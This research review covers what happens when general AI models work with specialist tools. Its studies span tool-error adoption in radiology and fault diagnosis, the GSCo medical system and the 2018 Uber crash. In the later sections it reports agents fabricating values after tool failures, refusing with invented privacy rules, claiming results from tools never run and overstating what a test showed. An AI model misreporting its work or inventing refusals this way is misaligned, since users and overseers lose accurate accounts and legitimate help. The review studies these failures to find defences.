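The simplest remedy is to tell the model to check its tools' output. In the radiology audit, an instruction to check automated findings against the image cut Haiku 4.5's commission errors from 83.3% to 50.0%, Sonnet 4.6's from 42.9% to 21.4% and Sonnet 5's from 20.0% to zero. Opus 5's rate stayed at 7.7%. With so few cases, none of these changes was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models' stated reasons still contained no mention of a conflict.

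Yang and colleagues compared three instructions on six models. The table gives the adoption rates for false results.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare the result with what you know | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| If the result conflicts with what you know, make a different check | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Tell the user about conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

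Adoption of false results fell most for search and the sub-agent when models were told to compare, but this instruction also made them reject correct results. Accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Nearly all of the drop came from one model, Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, so a developer would have to test the instruction on the model they use. The instruction to make a different check barely changed accuracy with correct results, but the models still adopted 70% of the false search answers.

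A check helps only if it gives the agent better evidence. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, showed this with agents that analysed small data tables. They altered what the tools returned but left the tables intact. When only the first result was false, an agent based on Haiku 4.5 completed 89% of 118 tasks. A second run raised this to 90% when the agent was told to verify the first answer, and to 100% when it was not. Human raters who reviewed 20 of the tasks scored the two methods equally, so the automatic scoring may have underrated the verification run. The plain second run succeeded because it could get the true data. In a controlled test with 24 other tasks, agents were right in 95 of 96 attempts when the second stage returned correct data, and in none when it returned false data again.

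A nodule detector will normally return the same false mark for the same scan, so repeating the call is a poor check. The agent needs a different source, such as a detector trained on other data or its own reading of the image.

Agents also tend not to check tool results unless forced to. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi offered their agents two kinds of optional verifier. After a false result, the agents called the first kind in 7 of 54 trials and the second in 19 of 55, and their accuracy stayed at around 80%. When the surrounding program instead sent every answer back for reconsideration, both models returned to 100% accuracy. Agents in other settings probably wouldn't recover so fully, because these problems were easy enough to solve without tools and only one call in each trial returned a false result. In 11 of 55 trials, the agent got the true value by repeating the call.

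### Labels, training and gates

A tool can also return a statement of its own reliability. Yang and colleagues added reliability labels to the altered search results and told the models to consider them. The models adopted 70.3% of the false results labelled "low", 74.9% of those labelled "high", and 75.4% of those without labels. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no significant effect. A detector's score is a similar label. The oncology agent gave firm advice about a mutation with a probability of 0.52, which suggests that a general model may disregard such scores too.

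Training has achieved little so far. The same team's most successful method showed models pairs of responses to a false result and rewarded the one that resisted it. At best, this lowered adoption of false results by 4.7 percentage points, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the tool's results were correct.

The models' internal activity looks more promising. The team trained simple classifiers on the activity of three models just after a code result arrived, using only cases where the model then accepted the result. The classifiers separated true results from false ones almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.993. Using this signal to change the models' behaviour worked less well. A mild adjustment to Qwen3-30B cut its adoption of false results from 58% to 45%, but a strong one reduced its accuracy with correct results from 100% to 10%. Using the classifiers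 as an alarm might be safer, though the team tested them only on arithmetic, where the model can often work out the right answer itself.

Liu and colleagues propose keeping unhelpful results away from the model. They use a gate, a small program that reads the text of the agent's work so far and decides whether to run each tool call the agent proposes. It reduced calls from 2.73 to about one per question. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.5% when the gate had learned from similar questions, and to 71.2% when it had learned from different ones. The gate has no access to the image or the tool's output, so it can't recognise a false result. It can only recognise a type of call that has seldom helped before. Liu and colleagues warn that it can also block evidence the agent needs. For example, if it blocked a call to a nodule detector, the general model would have to read the scan alone.

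## When the combination is less accurate than its own tool

A general model can reject a tool's correct result as well as accept a false one. Kim's October 2026 study of industrial fault diagnosis measured both errors. Its main experiment uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant simulation from 1993.

Kim used 150 simulated runs of the plant, 25 of them normal and 25 with each of five faults, such as a loss of feed or a sticking cooling-water valve. The tool was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, which Kim had fitted to 300 other runs. Seven general models received a text summary of how far each of the plant's 52 variables had moved from its normal value, and chose one of the six diagnoses.

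### Three calls for each run

Every model diagnosed every run three times. The first call contained the summary and some reference text about the plant, the second repeated the first exactly, and the third added the tool's diagnosis.

The repeat call is needed because a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently, even at the setting meant to make its output most predictable. If a model switches to "sticking valve" after the tool suggests it, the model might have switched anyway. In the 99 cases where the model was right at first and the tool was wrong, no repeat call gave the tool's wrong answer, but 14 of the third calls did. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain these switches.

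Giving the models the tool's diagnosis raised their average accuracy from 64.67% to 77.43%, still below the tool's own 83.33%. A plant that already had the tool would have lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by adding a model (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 12.0).

A perfect selector, right whenever either source is right, would have scored 92.76%. Some of that improvement would be luck, since even a model that picked one of the six diagnoses at random would raise the selector's score from 83.3% to 86.1%. Kim also chose this classifier over a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) because, in earlier tests, this classifier left more cases that only the general models got right, so there might be less to gain with another tool.

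### Where the errors occurred

Seven models and 150 runs make 1,050 pairs. Kim's counts are enough to rebuild the whole table.

| Who was right separately | Pairs | Combination right | Combination wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Only the tool | 295 | 155 | 140 |
| Only the general model | 99 | 84 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |
| Total | 1,050 | 813 | 237 |

The combination fell 161 pairs short of the perfect selector's 974. Missed corrections account for 140 of these pairs, and commission errors, which Kim calls harmful acceptances, account for 15. Counting only the false results a model accepts would therefore leave out most of the loss.

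Commission errors don't lower the combination's accuracy relative to the tool's, because the tool made the same mistakes. The combination lost 149 of the tool's correct answers (140 + 9) and corrected 87 of its errors (84 + 3), a net loss of 62 pairs, or 5.9% of 1,050. It kept 83% of the tool's correct answers (k = 0.83 in the accuracy formula) and corrected 50% of its errors (c = 0.50). To match the tool at that value of c, it would have had to keep 90% (k = 0.90).

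The models handled the tool's answers very differently.

| Model | Alone | With the tool | Corrections missed | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 16 of 25 | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 24 of 46 | 2 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 38 of 47 | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 17 of 46 | 4 of 12 |
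| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 28 of 58 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 2 of 58 | 9 of 12 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate model on its own but produced the most accurate combination, because it nearly always followed the tool. That combination was correct on only one more run out of 150 than the tool alone. Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the tool but made its mistakes on different runs, so choosing the correct answer whenever either one had it would have scored 93.3%. However, Opus never accepted a correction from the tool, so the combination was no more accurate than Opus alone.

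### False alarms and the mix of runs

The tool reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, a serious weakness that its overall accuracy does not show. The following shares of correct diagnoses are based on Kim's counts.

| Runs | General models alone | Combination | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.4% | 90.3% | 44.0% |
| With a fault | 58.5% | 74.9% | 91.2% |

Five-sixths of the test runs had a fault, but a real plant should run normally most of the time. If 90% of runs were normal and the rates in the table stayed the same, the tool would be 48.7% accurate, the combination 88.7% and the general models alone 91.7%. Always answering "normal" would be 90% accurate. The combination would be more accurate than either the tool or the general models alone if between about 26% and 76% of runs were normal.

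The main result therefore depends on the mix of runs. An engineer could reduce the classifier's false alarms by adjusting it for a lower fault rate, so this dependence doesn't show that the combination is better. But an operator who cared mainly about false alarms would have had good reason to prefer the combination to the unadjusted classifier.

### Other prompts, another tool and more reasoning

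Kim then tried to remove the loss by changing the prompt or the tool.

| Condition | Tool alone | Combination | Corrections missed | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3% | 77.4% | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Instruction to weigh both sources | 83.3% | 76.1% | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Same instruction, plus the model's first answer | 83.3% | 72.2% | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Random forest as the tool | 84.0% | 78.2% | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

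The instruction was to decide which diagnosis the evidence supported better, and not to defer automatically to either source. It made the models less likely to follow the tool, which they already did too rarely. Adding the model's own first answer eliminated commission errors, but the models then missed almost three-quarters of the corrections. That answer always came just before the final instruction, so its position may have mattered as much as its content.

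More reasoning effort helped the models alone more than it helped the models with the tool. In a test of four models, accuracy rose by 5.2 points without the tool and by 2.2 points with it, and the second gain could be due to chance. The models still missed about half of the corrections. Opus 5.5 typically produced no reasoning at the higher setting, so the test effectively covered three models.

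### Bearings

Kim also used three collections of vibration recordings from bearings, with random forests as the tools. In the CWRU collection, the two tools were right 91.7% and 95.8% of the time, and all 28 combinations scored below their better component. The tools made only six and three errors, so the general models had very little to correct.

The other two collections, Paderborn and XJTU-SY, allowed 22 comparisons with enough tool errors to analyse. The combination was clearly less accurate than its better component in three, clearly more accurate in one, and not clearly different in 18. All four clear results came from XJTU-SY, with a tool that was right 76.1% of the time. Combined with that tool, Qwen 3.8 was 15.9 points more accurate than the better component, while Opus 5.5 was 25.0 points less accurate in one comparison and 13.6 points less accurate in another. Combining a model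 with a tool therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but a developer can't predict from the tool's accuracy alone whether a given model will gain or lose.

Better evidence can make a general model harder to mislead. Damage to a bearing's outer ring causes vibration at a frequency engineers can calculate from the bearing's dimensions. Kim gave the models these frequencies for the CWRU recordings, explained which fault each one indicated, and then gave them deliberately wrong advice. Among cases the models could solve with or without the extra information, commission errors fell from 34.1% to 9.5% on average, after subtracting errors that also appeared in the repeat calls.

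On XJTU-SY, similar information led the models to call far more healthy bearings damaged (87.5%, up from 26.1%), even without advice. They also called fewer damaged bearings normal (0.6%, down from 48.3%), and overall accuracy barely changed.

### A prior, "not itself physical evidence"

The prompt may have caused some of the missed corrections. It began with the instruction to "use only the evidence and the static reference", then put the tool's diagnosis under the heading "CASE-SPECIFIC PRIOR (not itself physical evidence)" and attributed it to "an external diagnostic advisor". A prior is a belief held before examining the evidence. Taken literally, this wording instructs a model to disregard the tool, so Opus 5.5 may have been following its instructions. The prompt also omitted the tool's accuracy, which a model would need to decide how much weight to give the diagnosis.

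Kim acknowledges that the heading may have led the models to discount the tool. Other evidence suggests that such wording can matter. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) added a note saying that a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. Seven of eight models gave up 45% to 88% of their correct answers, and more authoritative notes had a stronger effect. A heading that presented the classifier as a tested instrument would probably have reduced missed corrections in Kim's study, but might also have increased commission errors.

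The wording can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 56 of 58 corrections under the same heading. Models also reject correct results from ordinary code. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined four models' wrong answers to mathematics problems from four datasets. For every combination of model and dataset, at least 15% of the errors occurred because the model kept its own reasoning even though the code had returned the right result.

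Nobody can yet tell how many of the 140 missed corrections were due to the models and how many to the prompt. Kim could find out by rerunning the 150 cases with a heading that states the tool's accuracy. This would be cheap, since all the Tennessee Eastman experiments together cost about $152 in model fees.

A smaller medical study also found that the combination was more accurate than the language model alone but less accurate than the tool. Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, predicted kidney injury in 300 hospital patients. The classifier was right for 82.3% of them, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model given four solved examples, was right for 68.3%. The team then gave the language model the five patient features that had most influenced the classifier's prediction, but not the prediction itself, and its accuracy rose to 75.3%.

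Even a perfect selector between the classifier and the language model (without the five features) would have gained little, scoring only 85.3%, because the language model was right and the classifier wrong for just nine patients. The study also gives a reason to distrust explanations that mention a tool's evidence. When the language model received the five features without the solved examples, it repeated many of them as its own reasons, but its accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%.

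### A combination that beat its tools

GSCo, a medical system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, did better than its best component. He, Nie and colleagues described the first version in *GSCo* (2024), and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the final paper in May 2026. The general model, MedDr, is a vision-language model trained on about two million medical examples. The tools are ten small image classifiers trained separately for each task.

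In one test, the classifiers learned from one collection of magnified skin images and then diagnosed images from another. HKUST (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.8420 for GSCo, 0.8292 for the best classifier and 0.7545 for MedDr alone. GSCo's gain over the best classifier is small, but the comparison is demanding because a hospital would not have known in advance which of the ten classifiers would do best.

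GSCo combines its sources differently from Kim's system. MedDr receives the image, the possible diagnoses and the answers of all ten classifiers, described in the prompt as "reference answers by other models". Unlike a single answer, the ten together also show how far the classifiers agree. In one example, five classifiers labelled a sample of colon tissue positive and five labelled it negative, and MedDr correctly chose negative.

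Besides the classifiers' answers, MedDr receives the known diagnoses of similar images, which a classifier finds by comparing the new image with stored ones. These diagnoses improved MedDr's average score on nine datasets at least as much as the classifiers' answers did. MedDr scored 0.544 alone, 0.747 with the answers, 0.750 with the similar cases and 0.768 with both.

The choice of general model still matters. In a study by He and colleagues, MedDr and an older model, Med-Flamingo, received the diagnoses of breast ultrasound images similar to the one they were diagnosing. A majority vote among those diagnoses was right 84.0% of the time. MedDr was right 87.8% of the time and Med-Flamingo 58.3%.

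SmartX Lab's *Towards generalizable AI in medicine via Generalist–Specialist Collaboration* (2026), the team's summary of the final paper, reports how MedDr responded to advice that conflicted with its first answer. When that answer was right, MedDr kept it in 94.5% of cases on a set of tissue images. When that answer was wrong, MedDr switched to the right one in 81.0% of cases on a set of chest X-rays. The corresponding rates in Kim's main experiment were 84.8% and 52.5%. But MedDr's two rates come from different datasets, so they don't show that it can do both on the same task.

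In a stress test, the team changed every classifier's answer to "normal". MedDr still identified 67.6% of the tumour images, which HKUST presents as a sign of robustness, but the system missed almost a third.

GSCo scored below the best single classifier on four of the 20 diagnosis datasets in the 2024 version, and below a majority vote of the classifiers on three others. On spine X-rays it scored 0.293, compared with 0.370 for AlexNet, a network design from 2012.

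A system for diagnosing plant diseases suggests why several tools may help. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026) paired general models with two image classifiers. Most of the gain came from cases in which one classifier was right and the general model chose its answer. When the general model rejected both classifiers' answers, it was right in only 3 of 22 cases with Gemma and 3 of 17 with Qwen. These images were probably difficult, but the result favours having a general model choose between tools' answers over letting it substitute its own.

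### Comparing with the best component

Developers should compare a combination with its best component on the same cases. If Kim had compared the fault-diagnosis system only with the general models, its gain of 12.8 points would have looked like a clear success. The studies of the oncology agent and RadAgent did not compare either system with its best tool alone.

Which component is best may depend on the cases. In Kim's experiment, the tool was best when most runs had faults, but the general model would have been best if nearly all runs had been normal. Test cases should therefore have the same mix as the cases the system will meet in use, and developers should report false alarms and missed faults separately. If there are several tools, developers should also compare the system with a majority vote or another simple rule, since GSCo sometimes did worse than such a rule.

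If a tool can do only part of the job, the comparison should cover that part. For a CT report, a tester could compare the nodules in the final text with the detector's list and count how many real nodules the general model removed and how many false ones it kept.

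## What agents report when a tool fails or is never called

In Kim's experiments, the tool always returned a diagnosis. In a hospital or a factory, a tool can run without returning anything usable, or never run at all. Validation measures a tool's errors when it returns a result, so even a very accurate tool offers no protection in these cases. The general model may report that it has no result, or it may give one that no tool produced.

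### When the tool returns nothing usable

For *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues wrote 1,024 requests in 16 fictional settings, such as banking, flights and medical results. Each request asked for an exact value that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin level. The team forced the agent to call the tool and made every call, including retries, return the same unusable response.

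A second language model sorted the agent's answers into four classes. The paper illustrates the classes with a tool that returned "#Zx!!" as an account balance.

| Class | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and reports the failure | "The account service returned an unreadable value" |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances" |
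| Hedged answer | Gives a value with a warning | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted" |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "The current balance is $4,182.30" |

The team calls unfaithful refusals and fabrications "dishonest", regardless of their cause. The main results cover only the 688 requests for a value that the tool was described as able to supply, because a refusal could be truthful for the other requests.

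When told to base its answer on the value the tool returned, the main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave 97 dishonest answers (14.1%), all but one of which were fabrications. The rate depended on the type of failure. Server errors and timeouts were labeled "status: error", while the other six types of failure were labeled "status: ok".

| Failure | Dishonest, told to rely on the tool | Dishonest, no such instruction |
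|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% | 30.2% |
| Garbled value | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Out-of-date or unavailable value | 18.6% | 7.0% |
| Required field missing | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Empty result | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Response cut off | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| Server error (signalled) | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Timeout (signalled) | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The agent almost always reported a failure honestly when the tool's response was labelled as a failure. Repeating "[REDACTED]" as if it were the balance also counts as fabrication, but a reader would notice it, so the 14.1% probably overstates how many answers would deceive anyone. Redacted values account for 39 of the 97 dishonest answers. An out-of-date value is more dangerous in a hospital, because last month's haemoglobin result looks just like today's.

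Without the instruction to rely on the tool, the overall rate was 10.2%. The instruction raised fabrication by 5.5 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 6 to 17 points in three other models. Developers often use ready-made agent frameworks that come with their own instructions. The team examined nine and found that none included instructions for what to do when a tool fails. With the instructions from CrewAI, one of the nine, 24.7% of answers were dishonest, though the team measured this with a simpler procedure.

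Other researchers have found similar behaviour. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken or missing tools, and the agents frequently guessed or simulated the outcome.

### Empty results and invented privacy rules

Every request in the study by Sethi and colleagues asked for a value that should have existed, so an empty response clearly indicated a problem. An empty list from a nodule detector can also mean that the scan shows no nodules.

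Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, tested four older models on tool responses that are ambiguous in this way. The responses were empty, incomplete or malformed but marked as successful, and 56.6% of the models' 396 usable answers were fabrications. Singh defined fabrication more broadly than the other study did, including answers such as "there is no profile data available", which present an empty response as a finding. The agents had no grounds for ruling out a failure, although calling these answers fabrications seems harsh when the record might really be empty.

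Singh then added a sentence telling the models to prioritise privacy and data security. Unfaithful refusals rose from one in 396 answers to 15 in 380, and nine of the 15 concerned medical records. One agent refused a request for a patient's allergy history "due to privacy and security protocols", although no such rule existed and the tool had returned no usable data. A doctor given that answer might seek permission when the real problem is a broken database connection.

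### A status line before the answer

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 97 to 6 (0.9%) by adding a short instruction. It told the agent to begin with the line "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED", and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had returned no usable value. With two other instructions, which told the agent to verify the result but did not require a status line, the rates were 4.5% and 6.5%.

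The team concludes that a model needs a named alternative to answering. That is plausible, but part of the improvement may come from the successful instruction's list of example failures, including "a redacted placeholder" and "unreadable text", which closely match the failures in the test. The improvement was also smaller when the team added the instruction to the frameworks' own prompts. The dishonest rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents.

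Another advantage of the status line is that ordinary code can read it. More than 99% of the answers marked FAILED were honest, while almost half of the answers that omitted the line were fabrications, so a program could block any answer without the line. However, the test contained no usable tool results, so an agent that always wrote FAILED would have got a perfect score. Before relying on the status line, a hospital would need to know how often the agent rejects good results, because each false FAILED would make a radiologist repeat work the tool had already done.

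### When the tool never runs

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, measured how often 13 models reported a tool's result without having run any tool. The tasks involved simulated weather services, calendars and patient records. An answer counted as fabricated if it asserted something that required tool output, such as a temperature or a booked appointment, when no tool had returned any. The table shows results for eight of the models.

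| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.0% |

These rates are low estimates, since Gurram's rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate was 65.5% when measured with the judge.

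Most of the fabrication came from the way the software read the models' output. The models were supposed to name a tool and its inputs, wait for the result, and then write a line beginning "Final Answer:", but nothing made them stop after requesting the tool. If a user asked for the temperature in Mumbai, a model could correctly request the weather tool, then write a final answer of 31 °C without waiting for the result. The software checked for a final answer first, and if it found one, it ended the episode without running the tool.

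The nine proprietary models produced 469 runs without a tool call. In 462 of them, the model wrote the action and the final answer together. The record of such a run contains a well-formed request for the right tool, followed by a plausible value. A person checking it could easily assume the tool had run, unless the log records execution separately from requests.

Gurram suggests making the model stop after an action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an action the software has not run. Native function calling, which has a dedicated format for tool requests, can also help. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 93.5% of runs with it, compared with 61% with this software.

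But the software was the same for all 13 models, and GPT-4o called a tool every time. The models also differed in what they wrote when no tool ran. By the judge's count, GPT-4.1-mini fabricated a result in 28 of 30 such runs, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 29 of 120. The fabrication rate therefore depends on both the model and the software, so a hospital that changes either one has to measure it again.

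Common ways of scoring agents can miss the problem entirely. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 63.4% of tasks right under simple text matching, because its answers mentioned the right city or event. It got 5.6% right when Gurram checked which tools had run and what they had returned. A model that rarely runs tools can even score well on tests with corrupted tool calls. An earlier version of the study counted Gemini 2.0 Flash as rejecting 95% of corrupted inputs, though it had hardly ever run a tool.

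### Reasoning training and invented tools

An agent can also act as if it had a tool that does not exist. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, examined whether training a model to reason makes this more likely. In one test, they asked models to use 296 tools by name but provided no tools. In another, they described tasks that needed those tools but provided only an irrelevant one.

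The clearest comparison used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tool-use tasks with reinforcement learning. One version had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other did not.

| Version | Hallucinated, no tool provided | Hallucinated, irrelevant tool provided | Score on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
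| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

These rates use a broad definition of hallucination. A response counted if it said the missing tool existed, called it, tried to create it, or simply answered the question. When the model had an irrelevant tool, calling that tool also counted. In one example, a model wrote that it had used the tool and found a restaurant at "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". In another, a user asked for a money-transfer function by name, and the model wrote a line of code calling it and explained what the call would do. Both counted, but only the restaurant answer contains an invented result. The 90.2% is therefore not the share of answers with made-up results, and it can't be compared with Gurram's 42.5%.

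The definition was the same before and after training, so the increase is real. It is less certain that reasoning caused it. The version that wrote out its reasoning also learned the tool-use tasks much better, and that alone may have made it more likely to call tools. But hallucination also rose when the team trained the model on school mathematics problems that involved no tools.

Larger models hallucinated much less, though reasoning versions still did worse than standard ones. With no tool provided, the hallucination rate was 1.0% for the standard version of Kimi K2 and 4.4% for its reasoning version. Two DeepSeek models had rates of 10.8% and 17.6%. Newer models have improved further. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task.

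Yin and colleagues found no remedy for the small model that worked well without weakening its tool use. Telling it not to use tools it had not been given lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest answers lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its score on tool-use tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The instruction did not give the model anything to write instead of inventing a tool. A status line like the one Sethi and colleagues used might have worked better, but Yin and colleagues did not try one.

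### Rejecting calls to unknown tools

Ordinary code can stop a call to an invented tool by comparing the tool's name with a list of registered tools and the call's inputs with those the tool accepts. Checking only the inputs is not enough, because an invented tool has no list of accepted inputs. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) gave ten models prompts designed to provoke invalid calls and collected 322 such calls. Only 37 named an invented tool, such as "wipe_disk". Of these, 34 occurred when the models wrote their calls as free text, and three when the interface enforced the format of the listed tools.

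The check rejected all 322 calls, but this was guaranteed because the same rules defined which calls were invalid. It can't catch a call to the wrong tool if the call looks valid. In a scripted test, Iyer gave one tool the inputs meant for another, and 61 of 400 such calls (15.25%) passed. In a catalogue modelled on real tools, where inputs overlapped less, 1.5% passed. Medical imaging tools may be especially easy to confuse, because a nodule detector and a fracture detector might both take only a scan identifier as input.

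A call to the right tool can also run without an error when its input is wrong. Gurram replaced one input in each agent's first call with a valid but wrong one, such as another patient's identifier. In runs where every call then executed without an error, 71.0% of answers were wrong, compared with 26.3% for the same tasks without the change. It was rare for an agent to notice the wrong input and repeat the call with the right one.

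This check also doesn't help when the model writes a result without calling a tool, as with the restaurant's address. To catch that, a program has to check the answer itself.

### Matching reported values to the log

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the software surrounding a language model issue a receipt for every tool call it runs. The receipt records the tool's name, key values and the number of results, and carries a digital signature that the model cannot forge. The model has to cite a receipt for each claim based on a tool's output. A program then checks whether the receipt exists and whether its values match the claim.

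On 1,800 artificial examples, the system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a tool had found nothing. It wrongly flagged 4% of correct answers. The paper reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average about 87%, so the figures don't quite match.

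A cruder check can do more harm than good. Gurram tested a program that withheld any answer containing a number absent from the tool results. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 62 answers. Only 24% of these came from tasks the model had got wrong without the check, compared with 56% of all tasks. This was partly because the program treated list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported values. Putting each reported measurement in a structured field would avoid that problem.

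A report can match its receipts perfectly and still be wrong. Basu acknowledges that receipts cannot detect false tool output, misleading paraphrases or faulty reasoning. A false negative may also match its receipt. If a nodule detector crashes and returns an empty list, the receipt records zero results, which matches the claim "no nodules."

The software that converts a tool's output into text for the model can also introduce errors. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) recommends checking whether this text indicates when a list was cut short or a value is only an estimate. If a detector finds nine nodules and the text lists the first five without mentioning the rest, a report of five nodules matches the text but is wrong.

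Agents can also claim more than a correct result supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that tested part of a plugin with a simulated client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. Anyone checking the log would have found that the test did run and took 19 milliseconds. The paper recommends that agents report what a test established and list separately what remains to be checked.

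### Making failure an explicit result

Sethi and colleagues propose converting silent failures into signalled ones before they reach the model. They did not test this, but their agent was almost always honest after signalled errors, which suggests that it would help. For example, a nodule detector could return "completed, nodules found", "completed, none found", "failed" or "input not suitable". Ordinary code could then allow the sentence "no suspicious nodules" only after "completed, none found".

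A tool that never runs cannot return a status, so the surrounding software would have to keep a list of required tools and mark each one "not run" until it finishes. This would catch the skipped calls in Gurram's experiment if someone had specified in advance which tools the task required.

The software can signal only the failures it detects. It can easily detect a crash, a missing field or an old date. But if the detector misses a nodule because the patient moved during the scan, it still returns "completed, none found", and the general model receives a false result in the correct format.

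## The 2018 Uber crash and the handover from perception to planning

A component can also detect an object correctly but leave out information the next component needs when it passes the detection on. This happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of March 18, 2018, before an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

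### How the car predicted movement

Self-driving cars divide the work much as the medical agents do. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), most current systems still consist of separate modules. A perception module detects and classifies objects, and a planning module chooses the car's path. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) explains that the modules exchange simplified descriptions, such as boxes around objects and the objects' expected paths, and that engineers can debug or replace one module at a time. But errors accumulate and information gets lost between modules, according to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026).

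Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path from its tracking history (its earlier positions) and a goal based on its class. For example, it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow that lane. The car changed its plan only if the predicted path crossed its own.

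When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. The software assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their speed to predict that they would cross, though only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

### The last six seconds

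The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. She was walking from left to right, and the car was in the right-hand lane.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the left lane |
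| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her to the right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency.

### What the handover lost

The sensors worked, and the system tracked Herzberg until the crash. But each time the software reclassified her, it predicted her path from her current position alone, which can't show whether an object is moving.

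Her earlier positions would have shown it. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet from the left edge of the road. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, she had just entered the lane to the car's left, which began about 20 feet from that edge according to the published lane widths. She had covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, a brisk walking pace. That lane was 13.6 feet wide, so at the same pace she would enter the car's lane about 2.3 seconds later, or 1.6 seconds before the impact. In the log, she is first partly in the car's lane at 1.5 seconds before the impact.

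A prediction like this would have left enough time to stop. The car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed roughly 140 feet to stop under the software's ordinary limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking could build up. It could have stopped without emergency braking if the software had recognised the danger by about 2.3 seconds before impact, about a second earlier than it did.

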